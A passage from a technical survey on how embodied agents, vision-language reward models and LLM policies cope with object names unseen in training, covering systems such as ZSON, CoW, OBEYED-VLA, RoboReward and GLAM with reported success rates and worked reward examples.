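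Much of that 8.1% comes from the apple, which the agent found in 14.7% of episodes, compared with 6.7% for the basketball, 6.0% for the television and 5.3% for the house plant. The random agent found the house plant in 4.7% of episodes, so the results don't really show that the name helped with that object. Even with familiar names, the agent did worse in unfamiliar homes than in its training homes, where its success rate was 45%.

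CLIPort and EmbCLIP both rely on trained layers to interpret the new word's vector. EmbCLIP's layers were trained on only eight goal vectors, and a network can learn a separate response to each of eight vectors without learning anything that applies to a ninth.

### Training on pictures, testing on words

In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) gave their agent many more goals to practise on by using pictures instead of names. The simulator takes a picture at a random spot in a scanned home, and CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the agent receives as its goal. The agent gets a reward for reaching the spot and facing the right way. This training needs no object labels, so they could generate 36 million episodes in 800 homes. At test time, they replaced the picture's vector with CLIP's text vector for a name such as "sofa". The swap works to the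 extent that CLIP's vector for the name is close to its vectors for pictures of the object.

The ZSON agent trained without any object names, so every name in the test was new to it. It succeeded in 31.3% of episodes in Gibson, a collection of scanned buildings, and in 25.5% in HM3D and 15.3% in MP3D, two other collections. Gibson and HM3D each had six kinds of object, while MP3D had 21. OVRL, an agent trained directly on the object-finding task, reached 32.8% on HM3D and 25.3% on MP3D, though it also received position and compass readings. ZSON's scores may be slightly too high because Majumdar and colleagues picked the best version of the agent using the same episodes they report.

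Most of ZSON's lead over the previous system, ZER, came from a pretrained image encoder and more training homes rather than from its CLIP goals. ZER learned its own vectors for goal pictures, then a mapping from object names to those vectors, and succeeded in 11.3% of episodes in Gibson. When Majumdar and colleagues gave ZSON the same training homes as ZER and an image encoder learned from scratch, it reached 15.3%. The other 16 points came from using a pretrained encoder for the camera images and 800 homes instead of 72. The extra homes lowered success with picture goals by 0.9 points but raised success with object names by 6.6, so variety in training seems to matter more when the goal is a word.

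Like EmbCLIP's policy, ZSON's has to act on the vector of a word it has never received, but it was trained on millions of vectors from the same space. It can also take longer phrases. In a few trial runs, it looked for a "kitchen sink" and a "bathroom sink" in the right rooms. But Majumdar and colleagues warn that searching where objects are usually found may mislead it when an object is in an unusual place, such as a stove in a bedroom.

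### Locating the object first

Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *CoWs on Pasture*, built CLIP on Wheels (CoW), a system that searches for a named object with no component trained on navigation. CoW builds a map from a depth camera and repeatedly drives to the nearest edge of the unexplored area. At each step, a frozen model compares the camera image with the object's name. When the match exceeds a threshold, CoW marks the spot on its map, plans a path there and stops when it arrives.

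CoW performed best with OWL-ViT, an object detector made from a CLIP-like model. It found common household objects in 26.7% of episodes and 12 uncommon ones, such as a tie-dye surfboard and a llama wicker basket, in 32.8%. The uncommon objects may have been easier to spot, so the higher rate does not mean that unusual names work better. Gadre and colleagues suggest that the detectors had encountered such objects in pretraining.

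They also tested a CoW that used CLIP itself to locate objects, on the four objects that EmbCLIP had not trained on. It scored 23.7% to EmbCLIP's 8.1%, though it had a depth camera and EmbCLIP did not. On MP3D, the same CoW matched ZSON on a measure that combines success with path length, but ZSON succeeded more often. Skipping training lowers success when the names are familiar. An agent trained to find the common objects succeeded in 66.4% of episodes, while CoW succeeded in 26.7%.

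Driving to a point on a map is easy to program by hand, but grasping is not, so Stone and colleagues (2023) kept a trained policy for their robot arm in *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. Their system, MOO, passes the camera image and the words naming the object to a vision-language model, which returns the object's location. The policy receives this location, the original image and the rest of the instruction. For "pick up the kettle", the policy gets the kettle's location and an instruction to pick something up, so it never has to interpret the word "kettle".

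This removes the difficulty that limited CLIPort and EmbCLIP, but the policy now depends on the locator. With exploration unchanged, CoW's success on common objects ranged from about 2% to 27.5% depending on how it located them. One detector, MDETR, scored 3.1% with uncommon names and 9.9% with common ones. CoW failed to locate objects that were in view about as often as it failed to bring them into view, and it failed to locate visible objects more often when the room contained a second object of the same kind.

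A detector may also ignore the part of a description that identifies the object. With OWL-ViT, CoW succeeded in 26.4% of episodes when the description gave the object's appearance, such as "small, red apple", but only 19.4% when it gave the surroundings, such as a plant on a dresser near a spray bottle. Adding a second object of the same kind lowered these rates to 19.4% and 16.1%. CoW succeeded in 19.2% of episodes where the object was out of view, such as a mug under the bed, which the detector cannot find.

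Some instructions don't refer to an object with a clear outline. Shridhar and colleagues point out that detectors built around boxes or outlines are unsuited to a pile of coffee beans or a square on a chessboard. In other cases the location is correct but insufficient, because a marked spot doesn't show that the object is a knife and should be held by the handle. MOO's policy could get this from the camera image, but only if it had learned what knives look like during its own training.

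### What has replaced these systems

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Vision-language-action models have replaced CLIPort, although some still use CLIP-style encoders. OpenVLA, for example, combines a language model with two image encoders, one of which, SigLIP, was trained on images paired with text. In navigation, later systems still handle finding objects separately from moving around, as CoW did. *From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 system that uses detection and segmentation models to map floors, rooms and objects, and follows instructions across several storeys.

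General-purpose models that take images and text are also replacing specialist detectors. Sui and colleagues tested both on cluttered tables of ordinary household objects. Two versions of Grounding DINO, a detector that many robot systems use, averaged 41% and 37%, while the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%. Grounding DINO repeatedly labelled a screwdriver as a marker, and in a pipeline that passes on only a location, no later step corrects this error. The general models are much larger and slower, but they can use common knowledge about objects, such as what a screwdriver is for.

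### A vision-language model that hides everything else

OBEYED-VLA combines a general model of this kind with a VLA. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (December 2025) argue that training a VLA only to predict actions weakens the link between words and images it learned in pretraining. They therefore use a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to choose the object, and train only the policy.

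A segmentation model outlines every object in view. The system draws a number on each outline, and Qwen3-VL selects the numbers of the objects that the instruction requires, such as the ketchup bottle and the bin. Qwen3-VL then uses cropped pictures of these objects to find them in the image from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Another model estimates depth. The system then blanks out everything except the selected objects and passes the policy a depth image, which shows their shape but not their colour.

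Vo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 2,000 real-arm demonstrations, 250 for each of eight grocery items. Each showed only one item on the table next to the bin, so the policy could learn to pick up whatever was there without using the name, and plain π0 appears to have done so. When the table held one item and the instruction named another, π0 and most of the other VLAs correctly left the item alone in only 10–15% of trials. The best of them, π0.5, did so in about 40%, and OBEYED-VLA in about 95%. In OBEYED-VLA, if Qwen3-VL selects no target, the policy's input contains no item to pick up.

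Unlike MOO, which removes the object's name from the instruction, OBEYED-VLA passes the full instruction to the policy. But the policy does not need to interpret the name, because OBEYED-VLA blanks out the other objects, which makes a crowded table look like the single-item scenes from training. With seven distractors, all from the training items, OBEYED-VLA succeeded in 79% of trials. Every VLA without this step succeeded in less than 10%.

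Vo and colleagues tested new objects using seven other grocery items, with one named item and four distractors in each scene. They also tested commands such as "place the left object in the bin" with three items arranged in a row. The table gives the percentage of successful trials with π0 as the policy.

| Input to π0 | Trained item, four distractors | Item named by position | New item, four distractors |
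| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full camera images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Selected objects only, in colour | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Selected objects only, as depth | 85 | 73 | 78 |

The gap between 11% and 78% overstates how much the system helps with new names. Plain π0 did no better with trained items in the same clutter, and at 5% it was well below the 20% expected from choosing one of five items at random, so clutter must have disrupted its movements as well as its choice. The drop from 85% to 78% within OBEYED-VLA better reflects how much a new name lowers performance, though each of those figures has a margin of error of about 7 points. Removing colour made little difference for trained items but added 8 points for new ones, probably because a new label looks unfamiliar while the bottle under it has a familiar shape.

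Most of the new items, such as the sauce bottles, an oil bottle and an orange coffee bag, have familiar shapes, since the training items included similar bottles and a green coffee bag. The test therefore involves new names and packaging more than new ways of grasping. The green coffee bag is also listed as a new item, despite being a training item. If it was the target in one trial in seven and the policy succeeded on it as often as on the other training items, its success rate on the remaining six new items would be about 77%, so this overlap matters little.

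The extra models lengthened a full control cycle with π0 to 0.78 seconds, of which π0 itself took 0.15 seconds. Vo and colleagues reduced the delay by running depth estimation in parallel and calling Qwen3-VL only when the set of visible objects changed. Episodes then took 13% longer than with π0 alone.

Most of the remaining failures came after the system had selected the right object, when the gripper knocked it or lost hold of it. Less often, the system failed because one item hid part of another. In one trial, a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard, the segmentation model outlined the two as one object, and the gripper hit the mustard bottle instead of closing around it.

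## Reward models given an unseen name

The CLIP-style encoders that help a policy find the named object in the previous section's systems can also supply the reward that the policy learns from. The reward model of Bahdanau and colleagues had no values for a word outside its training instructions, but a CLIP-style encoder gives a score for any name. However, a high score may mean only that the object is in the picture, not that the agent did something to it.

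### Similarity as a reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use CLIP as the whole reward model and train none of it. Let s be CLIP's vector for the current camera image and g its vector for a sentence describing the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. The reward at each step is their cosine similarity:

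r = s · g

Much of this similarity has nothing to do with the goal. Any picture of the robot resembles the sentence to some degree, because the sentence mentions a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add a baseline sentence that describes the ordinary situation, here "a humanoid robot", with vector b. They take the line L through b and g, and move the image's vector part of the way towards the nearest point on that line, its projection:

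r_α = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

Rocamonde and colleagues call this goal-baseline regularization. α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the vector moves. With α = 0, the formula gives the plain similarity, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, the reward depends only on where the image falls along the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". That direction may leave out something the task needs, so they treat α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

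In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, using one sentence per task and α = 0. One author watched 100 episodes of each task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Five poses, including kneeling and the splits, succeeded in 100% of episodes. Hands on hips succeeded in 64%, and crossed arms and standing on one leg in 0%. The researchers suspect that a robot with crossed arms looks too much like one that is just standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg.

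With three smaller versions of CLIP, the robot never learned to kneel, but with the largest public version it knelt in every episode. CLIP's agreement with human labels improved gradually across the same four versions, so a modest improvement in the reward can make the difference between complete failure and complete success. The robot's success also depended on the rendering. It knelt in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well.

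All eight sentences describe the same robot, so these experiments vary the pose and never the name of an object.

### Rewards for named objects

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) varied the object the agent was asked for. In a simulated home, the agent had to find a named object, lift it, or put it near another one. On an emulated Android phone, it had to open a named app, drawn either from ten common apps or from a larger set that included fifty less familiar ones. The policy started from random weights, and CLIP stayed frozen.

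The reward model measures how similar the image is to the agent's goal and to a fixed set of other goals from the same environment. It converts these similarities into probabilities using a temperature τ, as CLIP's training does. When the probability of the agent's goal exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

Baumli and colleagues also recorded the agent's true success, which the simulator could measure but the agent never received. It rose with the CLIP reward but stayed somewhat lower because CLIP made mistakes. Within their training budget, they did not see true success fall while the CLIP reward kept rising. Increasing the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions seldom give commands.

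CLIP had no training on this home or this phone, so every name was new to it as a reward model, though it may have seen the name in captions. But the published results are averages over families of tasks, which hide any names that CLIP scored badly. Baumli and colleagues also tested the agent on goals held out of its training. The simulator judged success in that test, so it measures how the policy handled new goals, not how CLIP scored them.

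Comparing goals with each other creates a separate problem for new names. Suppose a user asks for a "cup" while "mug" is among the alternatives, and the two names are equally similar to the picture. Neither name can then have a probability above 50%, so if the threshold is higher than that, the agent never receives a reward for doing what the user asked.

An earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2022), also used CLIP to reward a robot arm. Rocamonde and colleagues credit it as the first to succeed at this with written goals, but note that its CLIP image encoder had to be fine-tuned on a dataset made for the robot task.

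*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores a video of the whole episode instead of a single image. Its frozen encoder was trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text descriptions, and saw no robots. The reward, given at the end of the episode, is the dot product of the video and text vectors. The simulated experiments used three texts: "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" and "robot pushing red button". The second was for a task called Door-Close, so the text did not need the object's usual name. Agents trained on these rewards could complete the tasks before any training on the true reward, and earned more than twice as much true reward as two imitation methods given one demonstration each. However, each text names the main object in its scene, so the reward did not have to distinguish that object from another candidate.

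### When it is enough for the object to be visible

For some goals, a reward model can judge success almost entirely by recognizing the object. An agent told to find a kettle has more or less succeeded once the kettle fills its view, and a screen showing Gmail means that Gmail is open. Recognizing the kettle is not enough to judge whether the agent has lifted it, because the kettle is in view both before and after the lift.

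In an invented example, an agent is standing in front of a kettle. The goal sentence is "a robot holding a kettle" and the baseline is "a kettle on a table". The two sentences have a similarity of 0.80, and the formula above gives the rewards.

| Camera image | Similarity to the goal (reward with α = 0) | Similarity to the baseline | Reward with α = 0.5 | Reward with α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
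| Kettle out of view | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.763 | 0.950 |
| Kettle in view, untouched | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.768 | 0.934 |
| Kettle in the gripper | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.795 | 0.964 |

With the plain similarity, bringing the kettle into view raises the reward from 0.20 to 0.27, and lifting it raises the reward only to 0.29. Suppose an attempt to lift the kettle succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt knocks it out of view for the rest of the episode. Ignoring the few steps an attempt takes, trying earns an average of 0.29q + 0.20(1 − q) per step, while leaving the kettle alone earns 0.27. Trying therefore earns more only if q is above 0.07/0.09, or about 78%. An agent that is still learning succeeds far less often, so training pushes it towards standing still in front of the kettle.

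With α = 0.5, trying has a higher expected reward than not trying when q is above 16%. The kettle appears in both sentences, so its presence affects the reward less. An α of 1 is too high, because the agent then gets more reward with the kettle out of view than with it in view and untouched, and has no reason to look for the kettle.

The method of Baumli and colleagues avoids the error only if one of the alternatives describes the scene that is wrongly rewarded. Suppose the only alternative is "a robot holding a mug", which has a similarity of 0.23 to the picture of the untouched kettle and 0.24 to the picture of the lifted one. With τ = 0.01, the goal has a probability of 98% before the agent has touched anything. Adding "a kettle on a table" to the alternatives lowers this to 5%, while the goal still has a probability of 95% when the kettle is lifted. A list of other object names helps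 CLIP identify the object in the picture, but not detect whether the robot has lifted it.

Fine-tuning on the agent's own environment may not remove such errors. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on recordings of expert play in three games. They then took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and made them mismatch by reversing the recording, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, changing the order of two tasks, or removing one of them. The altered pairs still received high scores. This fits the kettle example, since a reversed recording contains the same objects as the original. None of the alterations replaced an object's name, but Huang and colleagues suggest that a similarity score may confuse "take the red pill" with "take the blue pill".

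These errors harmed the agents. In Minigrid, a game about navigating a grid and handling objects in a given order, an agent that received only the game's own rare rewards scored 24.9. Adding a CLIP reward based on the current image lowered the score to 12.4. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which uses no language, raised it to 55.5. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received similarity rewards for falling off a cliff.

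Huang and colleagues also compared false rewards with missing ones. They started from a perfect reward and either removed some of the rewards or added small false ones at certain places on the map. The false rewards did more harm because they give the agent something to pursue instead of the task, whereas missing rewards slow learning.

Their remedy gives each instruction's reward only once, and only when the similarity passes a high threshold. It also subtracts the fraction of steps on which that instruction passed the threshold in recent episodes, so an instruction that seems to match everything yields little reward. This raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5. The exploration bonus alone is a fairer baseline. Adding the corrected reward to it clearly raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge (from 0.174 to 0.267), changed it little in Minigrid (from 55.5 to 57.7) and greatly lowered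 it in the survival game Crafter (from 19.7 to 11.0).

The threshold may also suit some names better than others. Huang and colleagues set it using examples of successful behaviour. An object that is rare in CLIP's captions may have lower similarity scores throughout, so with a threshold chosen for common objects, the agent would get no reward even after succeeding.

By 2026, similarity had become one ingredient of a reward more than a replacement for it. The survey of progress rewards by Zhang and colleagues describes the scores of frozen models as a semantic prior that usually needs further processing, such as normalization or a threshold. In the same year, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, combined the similarity between image and goal with a penalty for resembling the first image of the episode:

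Φ = 0.7 · sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 · sim(image, first image)

If the kettle is in view at the start, the agent gains nothing by continuing to look at it. However, the penalty favours any change to the picture, including changes caused by knocking the kettle over.

To check the score Φ, they took frames 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the way through six successful episodes of simulated robot tasks. Φ rose between the first and last frames in all six episodes, and in 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring frames. Guessing would get about nine steps right on average, and at least 13 about 5% of the time. Small objects caused trouble, as in one task where the robot had to insert a peg only about seven pixels long in CLIP's input. The comparison did not include the start-image penalty alone, so it is unclear how much the words of the goal contributed. They trained agents with Φ added to hand-written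 rewards, and none of their tests gave an object a new name.

### Reward models trained on labelled behaviour

Another way to separate "the kettle is there" from "the robot lifted the kettle" is to train the reward model on examples of both. Giving the model images from before and after an action can also help, because an object visible in both cannot by itself account for a difference between them. Zhang and colleagues list LOReL, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2021, among the models that make this comparison.

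In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) obtained the reward from a model that receives a short video and a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and answers yes or no. They fine-tuned the vision layers of Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on human judgements of success, and kept its language layers frozen. The training data included about 547,000 episodes from a simulated house, where people had made up the tasks in their own words.

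The study compared Flamingo with a success detector designed for this house. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on successful and failed episodes, so guessing gives 50%. People reach only about 88% because they sometimes disagree.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New episodes of trained tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Trained tasks carried out by new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
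| New tasks carried out by new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

On new tasks, the purpose-built detector was no better than guessing, and Flamingo was only somewhat better, with 59.3% accuracy. Some of these tasks had object words absent from training, such as "train engine" and "bird", while others had new actions, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, or new descriptions, such as arranging objects in a square. The 59.3% covers all of these tasks, so Flamingo's accuracy on unseen names alone could be higher or lower. Its lead over the purpose-built detector may not come from language, since the two differ in architecture and in all of their pretraining.

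Balanced accuracy also determines the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which is about 81% when balanced accuracy is 59.3%. If the two rates were equal, the detector would accept about 41% of failed episodes, compared with about 17% on new episodes of trained tasks.

The scoring method also makes false successes more likely. Du and colleagues split each episode in the house into clips and count the episode as a success if the detector outputs "yes" for any clip. If each clip of a failed episode has a 10% chance of being wrongly accepted, and the errors are independent, an episode with three clips has a 27% chance of being counted as a success (1 − 0.9³).

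In a second experiment, a real robot arm inserted and removed gears. Du and colleagues added two pegs and a board that were absent from training. Flamingo's accuracy fell by at most 4.5 points, while the purpose-built detectors lost between 4 and 27 points. No instruction mentioned the pegs or the board, so the experiment tested unfamiliar visual input without new names.

A policy trained to imitate demonstrations that Flamingo selected as successful did almost as well as one trained on the purpose-built detector's selection (30% against 33%). This is an easier use of a detector than reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations already existed and no agent could search for behaviour that the detector wrongly accepts.

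#### Videos with the wrong instruction

Most collections of robot videos contain only successes, so a reward model trained on them can get every label right by always giving the top score, whatever the instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to write new instructions that each video fulfils only partly or not at all. In their example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove becomes a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove", although the pot is clearly visible. They also cut videos short to show unfinished tasks.

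They used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3-VL to score finished episodes from 1 to 5. The four-billion-parameter version had an average error of 0.845 points on their benchmark. The error was 1.075 when the shortened videos were left out of training, and 1.450 when both kinds of added example were left out. The benchmark includes human-checked examples made in the same two ways, so it favours models trained on such examples. A separate part of the benchmark consists of real robot attempts, including failures, scored by people. The added examples made almost no difference there (0.806 with them and 0.797 without).

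Lee and colleagues made sure that no task description appears in both the training data and the benchmark. However, most nouns in the benchmark may have appeared in training instructions, so a new description does not necessarily contain an unseen name.

They also trained a real robot arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks, in settings new to the reward model. With the larger, eight-billion-parameter RoboReward model, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%. It reached 75% when a person gave the rewards, but only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from 2025. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward, 90% with a person and 45% with Gemini. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

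#### Time as a label

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used no human labels. A frame 30% of the way through a successful video gets a progress score of 0.3. They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL on such frames, one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task is complete, and one to decide which of two frames is closer to the goal.

This method doesn't require the model to read object names, because every training frame comes with the instruction for its own video. A model could fit these labels well by estimating progress from the picture alone, for example by checking whether the gripper is holding something.

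Wu and colleagues tested the models on simulated tasks held out of reward-model training. They started with π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The progress model raised the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. They also tested two earlier reward models under the same conditions. The policy reached 57.4% with Robometer, which learns to predict progress, success and preferences between episodes together, and 53.4% with RoboReward.

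These differences are small. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by one to three points. The test also put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because it had learned to score finished episodes but here had to give a score every ten steps. As in the other two experiments, a held-out task can contain only familiar nouns.

### Frozen and fine-tuned reward models

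Hill and colleagues froze BERT to avoid overfitting, but reward models have mostly gained from fine-tuning. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearest comparisons in *Beyond Pixels*. They tested LIV, a reward model pretrained on kitchen videos, before and after fine-tuning it on five demonstrations per task. They changed the objects' colour and size and measured how well LIV ranked successful, partly successful and random episodes. The table includes this comparison and those from the work above.

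| Reward model | What was new in the test | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIV | Colour and size of objects | Rank correlation | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Flamingo | Videos of people's everyday activities, with their descriptions | Balanced accuracy | 50% | 62% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | Task descriptions | Average error, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.892 | 0.665 |
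| Large Reward Models, progress | Held-out examples | Average error, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.378 | 0.302 |
| Large Reward Models, completion | Held-out examples | Accuracy | 69.2% | 69.4% |

Most of the models performed poorly before fine-tuning, so it could not make them much worse. LIV could not rank episodes even of the original tasks, and Flamingo performed at chance. Fine-tuning taught them what success looks like in a particular kind of video, which is useful whatever the object is called. Fine-tuned models can still overfit, however. Flamingo reached 99% on the everyday videos it had trained on but only 62% on new ones.

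Results on real robots were more mixed. Wu and colleagues used progress scores to choose which of a robot's own attempts it should imitate. Success at putting a toy giraffe in a bowl rose from 38% to 57% with the fine-tuned model and to 45% with the original Qwen3-VL. Success at opening a drawer rose from 47% to 62% with the fine-tuned model but fell to 18% with the original. The original did slightly better at pulling a tissue out of a box, with 95% success against 88%.

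The systems also differ in which layers they freeze. Du and colleagues froze Flamingo's language layers and trained its vision layers, which protects the model's associations between related words, such as "cup" and "mug". Lee and colleagues froze the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL and trained its language layers. This protects information about what objects look like, which matters more for a new object. The systems differ in too many other ways to tell from their scores which choice is better for unseen names.

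None of the comparisons in the table changes only the name. A test of the name alone would keep the video fixed and replace one noun in the instruction. Given a video of a robot lifting a mug, the score should stay about the same for "cup" and drop for "kettle" or "dax". According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, some benchmarks pair videos with the wrong instruction to check that the score drops. They don't check that it stays the same for a synonym such as "cup", so a reward model that rejects every unfamiliar word would pass. The paraphrase test of *Rewarding DINO*, described earlier, checks that the score holds up under new wording, but a paraphrase can leave the noun unchanged.

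Xu and colleagues instead keep names out of the reward. A person, or the detector Grounding DINO, marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image for each kind of task. An image-matching model finds the same regions at the start of every new episode, and a tracker follows them. A short program written by a language model computes the reward from their movements. An automatic search adjusts the program's numbers to fit five demonstrations.

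Using a program learned from one box, a real robot arm learned within 30 minutes to open two other boxes that differed in colour, texture and size. It opened one in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 17 of 20. With an image-based reward model trained on the same demonstrations and a large collection of robot videos, the arm never succeeded with either box. The object's name matters only when someone or something marks the reference image, and a person can check that image before training starts.

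## Large language models as the policy

Hill and colleagues used BERT only to encode the instruction, and a separate network chose the actions. Two later papers made the language model itself the policy. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) introduced GLAM, which uses reinforcement learning to update every weight of Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow written instructions. The GLAM agent acts in a text-only environment. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaRP, which keeps the language model LLaMA frozen and trains small networks that connect it to a camera and a set of robot skills.

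### Scoring commands as text

GLAM's environment, BabyAI-Text, is a grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colours. At each step, a program describes what is in front of the agent in sentences such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The prompt contains these descriptions, the goal, the agent's last two actions and the six possible commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

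Flan-T5 does not write its answer freely. For each command a, made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, GLAM adds up the log probabilities that Flan-T5 assigns to those tokens as a continuation of the prompt. It then scales the results so that the probabilities of all the commands add up to 1:

score(a) = Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | prompt, w₁ … wⱼ₋₁)

π(a | prompt) = exp(score(a)) / Σ_b exp(score(b))

Suppose the only commands are "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward", and "turn" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After "turn", "left" has a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.1, so the two turning commands have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05. If "go forward" has a probability of 0.18, the three add up to 0.63. Dividing each by that total, the agent turns left 63% of the time, goes forward 29% and turns right 8%.

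Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 as an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The tasks included going to an object, picking one up and putting one next to another, always with eight irrelevant objects in the room. An agent that reached its goal after N of at most H steps received a reward of 1 − 0.9N/H. The 780-million-parameter model passed 80% success after 250,000 steps. A version that kept only the pretrained word vectors, with random weights elsewhere and a new output layer, was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps.

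### New words in a text world

Carta and colleagues then changed the words used in the environment without further training. In one test, they renamed keys, balls and boxes as chairs, tables and cars. In another, they replaced those nouns and all the colours with invented words, so a red key was a "faze dax". They also swapped the commands for synonyms, such as "rotate left" for "turn left", and translated the simplest task into French. The table gives success rates, and each result for the fine-tuned model comes from two training runs.

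| Task | What changed | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | Original Flan-T5 | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | Nothing | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | Nouns | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | Nouns and colours, to invented words | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | Commands, to synonyms | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Go to an object | Nothing | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Go to an object | Commands, to French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
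| Go to an object | Everything, to French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The agent handled invented names such as "faze dax" nearly as well as familiar ones such as "red key", though the paper's figures for the drop are inconsistent. Its discussion gives a drop of 13%, while its table of results shows a drop of only one point. An agent trained only to go to objects fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with invented words, a drop of about 10%.

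In the tests described earlier, such a result would show that a word's meaning did not guide the agent. Here the agent does not need the meaning, because the replacement affects the whole prompt and the same string appears in both the goal and the description of the room. Suppose the goal is "go to the faze dax", and the description reads "You see a croh xolo 1 step right, You see a faze dax 2 steps left". An agent can match the goal's words to the description and turn in the direction given there, even if pretraining supplied no meaning for "dax".

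This suits Carta and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the agent had learned the words for directions and distances independently of the objects. But it gives little evidence about how an agent handles names that users choose themselves. If a user asks for a "cup" and the description still uses "mug", the goal and the description don't match, and none of these tests created such a mismatch. Hill and colleagues' agent saw the objects in its room as images, so there was no text description to match against the goal.

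One task, unlocking a door, did depend on what a noun means, because the agent had to work out that it needed a key of the same colour. But the agent had not mastered this task even with the original words, so calling the key a "dax" had little room to lower its performance. The average also gives more weight to easy tasks, because agents finish them faster and so complete more of them.

#### Why new commands fail

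Replacing the commands with synonyms lowered success by 87%, to about the level of random actions. Unlike object names, commands are the policy's output. Training raises the probability of "turn left" in the right situations, but it raises the probability of "rotate left" only to the extent that Flan-T5's weights connect the two phrases. Carta and colleagues conclude that training helped with the synonyms, because the original Flan-T5 did even worse. This is weak evidence, since random actions did at least as well as the trained agent.

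Another experiment swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" before training. The agent performed worse at first but soon learned about as quickly as usual. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to associate a command with whatever movement earns a reward, even if that movement contradicts the command's ordinary meaning.

Command length may also have contributed. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, point out that adding up log probabilities favours short commands, because every extra token lowers the score. Training can correct this for familiar commands but not for new ones. In the synonym test, "take", "release" and "switch" are single words, while each movement command has two. In French, the movement commands have three words each, as in "tourner à gauche", and the others have one. An agent that prefers the short commands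 will stay where it is, which would explain why the French scores were so far below random. But length cannot explain everything, since the original Flan-T5 scored 0.26 when only the commands were in French.

### Replacing the food or the layout

Tan and colleagues tested a similar method, TWOSOME, on replaced object names. They froze LLaMA's original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix. The adapters have about 4.2 million parameters, compared with LLaMA's seven billion. TWOSOME also divides each command's score by the number of words in the command, which reduces the advantage of short commands.

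In a simulated home described in text, the agent learned to find a pancake and heat it in a microwave. Tan and colleagues then replaced the pancake with cheese, a hamburger, an apple pie or a pizza. The trained agent succeeded in all 100 episodes with each food, while LLaMA without the training succeeded in 64–85%.

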